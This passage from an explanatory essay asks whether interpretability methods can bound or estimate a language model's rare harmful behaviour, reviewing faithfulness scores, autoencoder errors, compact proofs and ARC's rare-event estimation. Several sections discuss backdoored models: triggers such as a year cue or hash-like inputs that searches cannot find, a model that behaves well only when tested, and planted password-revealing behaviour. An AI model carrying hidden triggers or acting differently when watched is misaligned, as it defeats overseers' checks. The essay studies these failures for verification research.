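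Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that predict computer code. They trained the models on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. With one attention head simplified, a model matched the original's predictions of repeated words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so a change in the inputs does not always make an explanation less faithful. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

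More recent results for GPT-2 are also poor, though harder to interpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for indirect-object circuits that each use 5% of the model's connections. The researchers found each circuit using one kind of sentence and tested it on others, including passive sentences and sentences about three people. On the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the best score was 0.42 and more than half of the scores were negative.

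These figures show that the 87% from 2022 is a poor guide to what an automatic search will achieve with a small circuit, even for the most studied task in the field. Most of the circuits were already bad on the sentences used to find them. For example, the circuit from ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences. The figures therefore don't show that good circuits break down on new inputs.

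### What the feature tools fail to reconstruct

Circuits explain one task at a time, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to explain all the activity in a layer. Their remainder is the difference between the original activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If this error were random noise, a developer might reasonably expect it to contain nothing important.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error sparse autoencoders leave is far from random, since it can be partly predicted from the original activity. They studied about 247,000 samples of activity from each of several open models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. A linear formula applied to the original activity predicted 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error. A similar formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the error itself, depending on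 the autoencoder.

Larger autoencoders made smaller errors, but mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. The part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, even as the autoencoders became many times larger. If that trend continues, making autoencoders bigger will not remove it. This part also increased the model's prediction error, roughly in proportion to its size. A new autoencoder trained on this part produced features that were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part.

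Autoencoder errors have structure, but there is no good evidence that they concentrate on the parts of a model's activity that matter most, let alone on anything harmful. An earlier experiment, which Engels and colleagues describe, found that these errors harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that they fell on something especially important. The effect disappeared when later researchers replaced the random changes with more realistic ones, based on the difference between two real samples of activity.

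For a safety claim, the main problem is that the errors are consistent. If larger autoencoders fail on the same text as smaller ones, a developer cannot treat several of them as independent checks. Average prediction error might not reveal these failures, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct next word. The rebuilt activity could leave that probability unchanged while making a dangerous alternative much more or less likely.

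Anthropic has used such features to trace whole computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer model with up to 10 million features that are easier to read. The replacement model with the most features chose the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure is for fairly difficult cases.

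To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added back whatever the features had failed to reconstruct and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly. It would score 100% for faithfulness on every prompt, however little the features explained, because the added corrections contain the rest. The researchers warn that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they changed individual features and checked whether the original model responded as predicted. It generally did, with some deviations.

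The diagrams they draw from this, called attribution graphs, show how features on one prompt influence each other and the output. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers cut the number of features and other elements by a factor of about ten, and the share of behavior the graph explains falls by 20%. The corrections appear in the graph as errors with no known cause. The graphs also show what information attention moves, but not why. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That figure measures how often researchers felt they had learned something, and even a satisfying graph can omit a lot.

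### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A score can also be high when there is nothing to explain. In the paper named after the dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, then trained a simple detector on its internal activity to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The detector did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Random weights still preserve information about the words in a sentence, so a detector can pick up differences in wording. Its accuracy shows that this information is present, but not that the network works out whether a review is positive.

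Méloux and colleagues separate four ways an explanation can go wrong. The result may depend on chance, such as which inputs the researcher sampled. The type of explanation may be unable to fit the network well. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Finally, the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. A high score is good evidence only against the second problem, a poor fit. The other three can occur with an excellent score, and the detector for film reviews is an example of measuring the wrong thing.

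They consider competing explanations the most fundamental of these problems. When a network has several mechanisms that can each perform the task, different experiments may find different mechanisms, and every researcher may report a good match. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a mild example. Collecting more inputs of the same kind would not help, but interventions designed to distinguish between the competing explanations might.

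Their remedy starts with a precise statement of what the score measures. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network and how often to ask each one, which together form a distribution μ. The researcher also chooses the kinds of explanation to allow and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The explanation's error is then the average

*R* = E[*D*(explanation's answer to *q*, network's answer to *q*)],

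where *q* is a question drawn from μ. A question can be about an ordinary run or about what would happen if someone changed part of the network. The researcher reports *R* with a margin of uncertainty and repeats the analysis on comparison networks, such as one with random weights or one that has finished only part of its training. If a method scores 87% on a trained network and 85% on a random one, the 87% says little about what training produced.

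This proposal would correct some serious errors and make the limits of a score much easier to see. But a margin of uncertainty covers only the questions in μ, so if μ contains no rare triggers, even a very precise estimate of *R* gives no information about them.

### What a score would have to report

An average error does limit the remainder somewhat. Suppose *D* runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for complete disagreement, and its average is *R*. The share of inputs where *D* is at least *t* cannot be more than *R*/*t*, since a larger share would by itself push the average above *R*. An average error of 0.01 therefore allows complete disagreement on at most 1% of inputs. To rule out complete disagreement on more than one input in a million, the average error would have to be no more than one in a million, and only a very large test could confirm that.

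A high faithfulness score can support a claim about how often a model does harm if the acceptable rate is fairly high, the inputs stay the same, and errors cannot cancel out. Errors can cancel out in the percentage of logit difference recovered, which also measures the wrong kind of disagreement for most safety purposes. If an explanation predicts that a model will do no harm, the harm rate can't exceed the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree about harm. A developer needs to know that share, and the logit difference between two names doesn't measure it.

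An explanation can also score almost perfectly while leaving out rare harm, as the explanation of the door did. A developer should therefore report a separate score for inputs known to cause harm. The explanation "this model never does harm" would fail on all of these inputs, while a good explanation would get most of them right. This score provides little evidence about kinds of harm that nobody has found yet, but it prevents an explanation from passing just because harm is rare.

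The report should also give the spread and the worst case, and describe how the researchers searched for bad inputs. Wang and colleagues' circuit looked complete when they tested random sets of heads, but not when they searched deliberately for bad sets. Any search can miss the true worst case, and a weak one makes an explanation look better than it is. Researchers should also set the omitted parts to values they never take on ordinary inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso came closer to this by mixing their replacement sentences more freely. Pessimal ablation is the extreme version, and its score can be a guarantee.

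Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five separate dimensions, which should make one high score less persuasive. But nobody has shown that any combination of scores predicts whether something rare and harmful remains in the unexplained part. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues came closest by testing metrics on valid and broken explanations, though their simulated systems were far simpler than a language model.

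A larger version of that experiment could settle the question. One group would give half of several hundred language models a harmful behavior, triggered by anywhere from one input in a hundred to one in a million. Other groups would explain each model and publish their explanations' faithfulness scores before learning which models had the behavior. If high-scoring explanations missed harmful mechanisms as often as low-scoring ones, the completeness view would be right to disregard the scores. If the explanations of 300 models with a harmful mechanism all scored above some high threshold and none missed the mechanism, developers could be 95% confident that explanations scoring that high miss fewer than about 1% of similar mechanisms. Some of the models would need to have learned their harmful behavior in ordinary training, because a mechanism that nobody planted may be harder to find.

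## Can the remainder be bounded by proof?

A faithfulness score describes only the inputs and interventions that researchers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input, so it might supply the limit on the remainder that the bounding view needs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many for this. Researchers have therefore tried to use mechanistic explanations to make proofs shorter. They have succeeded with very small networks, though the shorter proofs also guarantee less.

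### Assuming the worst

These proofs rely on pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts of a network their most damaging values. If the network still gives the right answer, it will do so whatever values those parts actually take.

In the door network, a researcher who has explained only units 1 and 2 must allow for units 3, 4 and 5 each being 0 or 1 on any input. For an authorized person outside lockdown, the worst case is that only unit 5 fires, which adds −3 and keeps the door shut. For everyone else, the worst case is that units 3 and 4 fire without unit 5, which adds 5 and opens it. The researcher therefore can't guarantee the right outcome on any of the 80,000 inputs, although the door responds correctly to 79,993 of them. A guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful is called a vacuous bound.

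Explaining more of the network improves the guarantee. If the researcher shows that units 4 and 5 always fire together and so cancel, only unit 3 remains unknown. Unit 3 can only push the network towards opening the door, so the guarantee now covers the 10,000 inputs on which the door should open, or 12.5% of the total. If the researcher also reads from the weights that only code 7291 activates unit 3, the guarantee rises to 79,993 inputs, which is the true figure.

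### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to trained networks. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, but each has only one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right.

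The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network also uses information about each number's position, and a path that bypasses the head carries the last number to the output. Both seemed unimportant. Setting the effect of position on attention to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

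Each proof has two parts. One is a procedure *C* that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network *M* of this design,

*C*(*M*) ≤ E[*f*(*x*, *M*(*x*))].

Here *x* is an input drawn from a stated distribution, *M*(*x*) is the network's output, and *f* is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The right-hand side is therefore the network's true accuracy, and *C*(*M*) is a guaranteed minimum for that accuracy. The researchers write the argument once and then run *C* on each network. A proof is compact if running *C* takes much less work than running the network on every input.

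A proof that uses only part of the explanation works as follows for the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20:

1. Note the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20.
2. Replace the other two numbers with copies of just one of them. This gives one simplified case with two 12s and another with two 31s.
3. Assume that the numbers come in the least favorable order, since the explanation treats position as noise.
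4. If the network would still answer 50 in both cases, count the original sequence as right. Otherwise, count it as wrong.

This is valid because the head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can be no worse than the worse of the two alone. Many sequences share the same simplified cases, so the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence.

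Even shorter proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. They treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a single group and assume each harms the output as much as the worst of them. They count a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. In one network, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network. Some of the average results were:

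| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Use simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 787,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| The same, without a correction for contradictory worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 10.9 million |
| Use a cruder limit on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | all but about 57 sequences |

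The 95.31% guarantee allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks make, even though it looks close to the true accuracy. A proof that works out the worst case for two parts of a network separately may use different values for the same number, such as 5 in one part and 60 in the other. This is a common reason that guarantees are weaker than they need to be. The correction in the table removes the contradiction, which doubles the guarantee.

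The method works better when the number of inputs grows than when the proofs are shortened. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence through the network would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the proof based on simplified sequences took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

Better explanations also led to better guarantees. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and their guarantees were generally higher for networks where this was closer to true. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how good an explanation is by the length and strength of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider compact proofs promising, because they reward several qualities of a good explanation at once. Such proofs are a stricter test than the usual faithfulness scores, since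 an explanation cannot do well by leaving out parts that happened not to matter on the test inputs.

### Small errors that multiply

The direct path barely affects the networks' accuracy, yet a crude bound on its effect reduced the guarantee to almost nothing. Ordinary ablation measures how much a part matters on typical inputs, but a proof also has to rule out small errors in several parts all pushing the output in the wrong direction at once.

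The gap between the typical and worst cases grows with the number of errors. If 100 errors each add or subtract 1 at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 10, but in the worst case it is 100. The gap can be much wider when each part of a network multiplies the errors from the previous part.

Gross and colleagues measured this in the calculation that determines how much attention each number gets, which multiplies four tables of weights. They removed the main pattern from each table, and what was left looked like noise. In one network, the product of these leftovers changed the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the leftovers could not reverse the order of even neighboring numbers.

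However, the limit of 1.85 came from multiplying the leftovers together, which takes more computation than a very short proof allows. Multiplying the sizes of the leftovers instead raised the limit to about 43 with one measure of size, and to 2,732 with a measure that takes less computation. An error of 2,732 is equivalent to raising a number by about 390, when the numbers only go up to 63. A more careful method lowered the limit to 97, equivalent to raising a number by about 14. With that limit, the proof covered only sequences in which the largest number was much larger than the others, and it guaranteed about 29% accuracy.

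The leftovers were not pure noise either. Replacing them with random values of similar size lowered the average greatest change in relative attention from 1.85 to 1.31, a difference of about four standard deviations. The researchers suspect that training allows larger errors for larger numbers because these usually lead by a wider margin. The pattern was harmless here, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating an unexplained part as random just because it looks random.

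Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, understandable reason why their errors do not build up. If so, better explanations alone would not make short proofs strong. Researchers would have to accept longer proofs or replace worst-case limits with estimates of what usually happens, which the next section covers.

### From arithmetic to a small language model

Larger models rely heavily on layers of ordinary neurons, which the networks that find the largest number don't have. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed such a layer in one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons computed one from the other.

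Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with φ running from −π to π. Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer, *k* is a frequency that the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer, so the network favors it.

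This explanation also limits the error. The part of the curve that matters never has a slope steeper than 2, so it stays close to the top of a narrow rectangle. The researchers could therefore add up the possible errors from the widths of the rectangles, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The guarantee covers every pair, but it applies to how closely the layer follows the formula, not how often the network is right. Yip and colleagues count it as meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity being calculated, which is a modest standard. The result is still encouraging, because knowing how the neurons fit together kept the total error bound small enough to be useful.

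*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to study small networks that learn a rule for combining any two elements of a mathematical group, the algebraic task for which two teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms. With a more complete explanation, the researchers could guarantee a level of performance for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out not to work in the way the researchers had proposed. A failed proof can therefore reveal that an explanation is wrong, even if the network performs well.

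Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe and tries it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activity of many layers from a single list of features. The recipe then limits the error one layer at a time:

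error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before it) + new error in the layer,

where *K* is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose that *K* is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1. After four layers, the limits are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0, so the possible error has grown fortyfold although every layer is equally well explained.

The recipe is meant to guarantee a low average prediction error on a given dataset. The guarantee is vacuous for the full story model and meaningful only within a single layer of neurons. This is partly because several features often act on the same neuron, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers penalized this overlap when they trained the crosscoder, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.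 The change should make future guarantees tighter, but it does not stop errors from growing between layers.

### Guarantees near particular inputs

A less ambitious approach is to prove something about inputs very close to a known example. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for circuits in image networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They joined each circuit to the full network so that both received the same image, then used neural network verification software to check whether any image close to the example could make the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Their search removed a component from the circuit only if the software proved that no such image existed.

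One of the networks tested recognizes handwritten digits and has 10,479 parameters. Each circuit had to match the network on three images and on every variation in which no pixel value changed by more than 0.01. Circuits found in the usual way, by checking only the original images, met this standard for 19% of the sets of images. Across four image tasks, the figure ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. The certified circuits always met the standard, by construction. For digits, they contained about 16 of the network's 31 neurons, compared with about 13 for the ordinary circuits, and took ten minutes to find instead of less than a second.

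Hadad and colleagues also ran a restricted form of pessimal ablation, in which the omitted parts could take any values they would have on a nearby image. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their average values passed this test only 33–63% of the time, depending on the task and the method.

Larger neighborhoods required much larger circuits. When pixel values could change by up to 0.05, the certified circuits for digits needed about 29 of the 31 neurons. In this small example, a partial explanation had to be nearly complete to carry a guarantee over a wider range of inputs, as the completeness view would predict.

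Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with much larger models, including versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They certified facts about attention, such as whether a head keeps attending most to the same word. In the smaller GPT-2, they reexamined two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by ordinary inspection as detectors of repeated names. One head behaved as expected on all 60 prompts and the other on 36. They then allowed each of the numbers that represent the words to change by up to 0.0005. They could certify that the first head kept attending most to the same word on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the second head on only one.

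These neighborhoods are too small to contain any other sentence that a user could type. Even at a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, the allowed change is only 3–7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different word. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic region, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, in the first layer of a very small language model. They could certify a head's main target in that region in 57% of cases at best.

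The strictest guarantees apply only to a model's first layer. For deeper layers, the method estimates the approximation error from samples and adds a safety margin. Searches found no counterexample in 450 cases, which is good evidence but not proof. In the larger GPT-2, the method could certify 41.1% of cases, while a direct search for failures found none in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes. None of these results limits harmful output, because an attention head can attend steadily to the same word while the model writes something dangerous.

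### Defining harm and limiting rare cases

Gross and colleagues point out that their method works with any measure of performance that has a formal specification. Writing that specification is the hardest part for a property like harmfulness, because nobody has a formula for a harmful reply as they do for the largest of four numbers. A developer can specify a narrow rule, such as a maximum payment, much more easily than a general ban on deception. A second network could classify replies as harmful or harmless, but the proof would then cover only that network's classifications, including its mistakes.

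Proving that a circuit matches the full network, as Hadad and colleagues do, avoids having to define harm. People could then read the circuit and judge whether it is safe. This approach seems more promising for general-purpose models, provided the circuit is small enough to understand and the guarantee covers the inputs that matter.

Even with a good definition, a limit on average errors may be far too loose to rule out rare harm. The gap between the true accuracy of 99.92% and the guaranteed 95.31% is 46,000 times a harm rate of one in a million. Ordinary testing on 100,000 random sequences would also estimate average accuracy much more precisely, to within about 0.02 percentage points.

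Gross and colleagues reply that their proofs do not depend on one distribution of inputs. A developer can give more weight to the inputs that matter most. Because the proofs bound errors separately for different groups of inputs, they can also bound errors for any mix of valid inputs an attacker might send.

This reply is stronger than the average figures suggest. The proof counts a sequence as right only if it has shown that the network must answer it correctly, so the 95.31% consists of sequences with no errors at all. That is the zero harm rate that the bounding view assumes for explained inputs, and random testing cannot establish it. (The proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to close this gap, but have not done so themselves.)

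The proof guarantees nothing for the other 4.69% of sequences, and an attacker could send only those. A developer could refuse them, but would then turn away about one sequence in 21 to prevent errors that occur on about one in 1,250. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

### What would settle the question

Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and that the difficulties with proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks. AI systems may be able to write much longer and cleverer proofs than people, but they could not find a short proof where none exists. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the one attempt to cover a whole language model gave a vacuous bound.

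A meaningful proof covering the whole 33-million-parameter story model would change this assessment. It could show that the model never reveals a particular password on at least 99% of all possible prompts of up to 50 words, and identify those prompts. The same method should fail to certify the trigger prompts for a copy of the model that researchers had trained to reveal the password. A proof about average harm on ordinary traffic would have to establish a rate well below one in a million, because three million tests without a failure can already support that figure.

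Researchers could then repeat the proof on models with more layers. If the share of certified prompts stayed high and the work required for the proof grew no faster than model size, developers could reasonably expect proofs to bound the remainder in much larger systems. If the share fell sharply as models gained layers, even when researchers had explained almost every component, worst-case proof would be useful mainly for small components and narrow rules.

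## Can rare failures be estimated from a network's structure?

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe by reasoning from its weights. If a detector outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the catastrophe rate is the detector's average output. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of such an average, deduced from a network's structure instead of from sampled runs. Unlike a worst-case proof, it can be based on the assumption that unrelated errors in the network mostly cancel, so it may come much closer to the true rate, but without any guarantee.

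### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC starts from what it calls the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think they are linked, then correcting for the link. For example, in the formula "(*x* and *y*) and (*y* and *z*)", suppose each letter is equally likely to be true or false. Each half is true 1/4 of the time, so if the halves were independent, the whole formula would be true 1/16 of the time. But *y* appears in both halves, so the formula only requires *x*, *y* and *z* to be true, which happens 1/8 of the time. A reader can see the repetition and correct the estimate without trying any inputs.

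The same reasoning can give estimates far below anything that testing could reach. Suppose a researcher learns that a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The catastrophe rate is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three separate rates takes roughly three million samples, a million for each. Observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30 years of testing at a billion samples a second.

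However, if an unexplained link makes the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. The three separate rates would be the same with or without the link.

A researcher who checked all three conditions on the same three million inputs would probably notice a link that strong, because about three of the inputs would cause a catastrophe. A weaker link is much harder to notice. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. The trigger raises the rate of each condition by only 0.1%, and there is only about a 0.3% chance that it appears in three million inputs. The catastrophe rate is then 10⁻⁹, still a billion times the estimate.

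Without independence, the separate rates guarantee only that catastrophes happen on at most one input in a million, since the three conditions cannot all hold more often than the rarest one does. The rest of the reduction depends on the absence claim that nothing links the conditions, and a link could be in a part of the network that nobody has explained.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule of never assuming that unchecked behavior resembles behavior that has been checked. It illustrates the rule with the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

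Suppose someone wants to estimate the average score of 2³⁰ numbers, each of which scores +1 or −1. They check 1,000 and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. An ordinary sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts at zero, because there is no obvious reason for either score to be more common. One number's score is assumed to reveal nothing about another's, so the expected score of each unchecked number stays at zero, and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

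The rule makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it recognizes a test, since its good behavior in tests isn't evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But the rule applies equally to bad behavior. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and nobody can explain why, a mechanistic estimate doesn't use those results to predict its output on other inputs. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist if the network always output 1, but a developer who saw a catastrophe in each of 100 tests should act without waiting for that explanation.

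### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. In ARC's notation, a network *M* with weights θ takes a context *c* and an input *x* and outputs a number. An estimator *G* receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. ARC conjectures that every network design has such an estimator, and that for any weights there is an explanation that meets these conditions:

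- **Length:** π is no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights.
- **Running time:** *G* takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))].
- **Method:** *G* is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the mean squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01, *G* has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and its estimate has to be as accurate as the average of those runs.

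An earlier version of the principle had no context, so the explanation could contain the right answer and *G* could copy it without using any information about the network. In the current version, the context *c* is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed, and each context poses a different question. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ questions, and a list of the answers would be far longer than the length condition allows, so the explanation has to describe the network in a way that helps answer many different questions.

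The error condition is still weak in two ways that matter for safety. It averages over contexts, so an estimator could meet it and be badly wrong about one dangerous context. It is also easy to meet for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and the estimator has time for a million runs. Random sampling has a typical error of √(10⁻⁹/10⁶), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻⁹, so it would meet the condition.

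A useful estimate of a rare catastrophe therefore has to be much better than sampling. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every possible network would far outperform sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, which is plausible but a separate conjecture.

Somebody also has to find the explanation. In another version of the principle, a second process builds it during training, updating it as the weights change and using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC thinks that even doubling the total compute would be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. The process runs during training because the finished network might be impossible to analyze. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying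 them after training would be hopeless. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use ARC's method.

### Rare words in small language models

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests might never include that cue, but every input would include it once the year arrived. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the problem measurable by asking how often a language model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one, given a certain kind of random text. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of text, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

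For each model and kind of text, the researchers chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the target token.

Two of the methods search for inputs that make the network produce the target token. They draw inputs from a new distribution in which such inputs are more common, then weight each one to correct for the change. For instance, an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One method adjusts each position in the text separately, while the other changes one input token at a time and can find combinations that together produce the target.

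The other two methods don't need to find such an input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the presumption of independence. It records the model's internal activity just before the output on about 65,000 inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton could only ensure that they were uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

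For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty was *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average penalties were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
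| Search, positions separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, combinations of tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Recombining the activity was clearly better than guessing, but both search methods did better still. Giving the recombination method many more samples helped only up to a point, and it never matched the search methods. Wu and Hilton concluded that the method's independence assumption was poor. The result is discouraging for ARC's approach because it relies on that assumption most.

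They remain interested in methods that do not search for triggers, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, so no practical search would expose a model that misbehaved only on such inputs. But it is easy to estimate how often random inputs give that string by treating the output as random.

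Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and kinds of text. They objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, and a developer would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, the search methods often found no examples of the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as exactly zero. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

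Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that approaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be treated as the last of nine steps, each with a one in ten chance of following from the one before. The method gradually moves samples of internal activity towards the target token and multiplies the chances of the steps. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because its errors were usually overestimates.

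A developer might prefer a method that overestimates the failure rate when it is wrong, but assuming independence does not ensure this. In the example of the three conditions, that assumption made the estimate far too low. Parulekar and Liu's method also makes an independence assumption, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor model of how the internal activity is distributed.

Predicting one token after random text is also very different from predicting whether an AI agent will carry out a harmful plan. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could judge longer outputs, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. They also suggest testing for deception with a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input a model might receive in use. A claim that deception is absent would then become a claim about its rate. That rate could be extraordinarily small,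 though, and catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a safe model never met the definition by accident.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has made the most progress on problems that involve no training. One of them is to slice a ball through its center with many random planes, keep one side of each, and estimate how much of the ball is left. Each plane alone removes half, so if the cuts were independent, ten planes would leave about a thousandth. But the amount left also depends on the angles between the planes. If the perpendiculars pointing into the two kept sides are 60 degrees apart, two cuts leave a third of the ball instead of a quarter.

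The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithm adds one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the remaining region. It then calculates the polynomial's exact average without testing any points in the ball. The algorithm is competitive with sampling. The problem is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. ARC has since developed more general methods for averages of random products, but in 2025 it had no solution for planes chosen by training.

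Networks with several layers are harder because dependence between neurons builds up from one layer to the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer networks with random weights. Its method starts with statistics of the input and calculates how each layer changes them. The simplest statistics are averages, followed by how much pairs of neurons vary together, then three-way and four-way relationships. Each further statistic corrects for dependence that the simpler ones miss.

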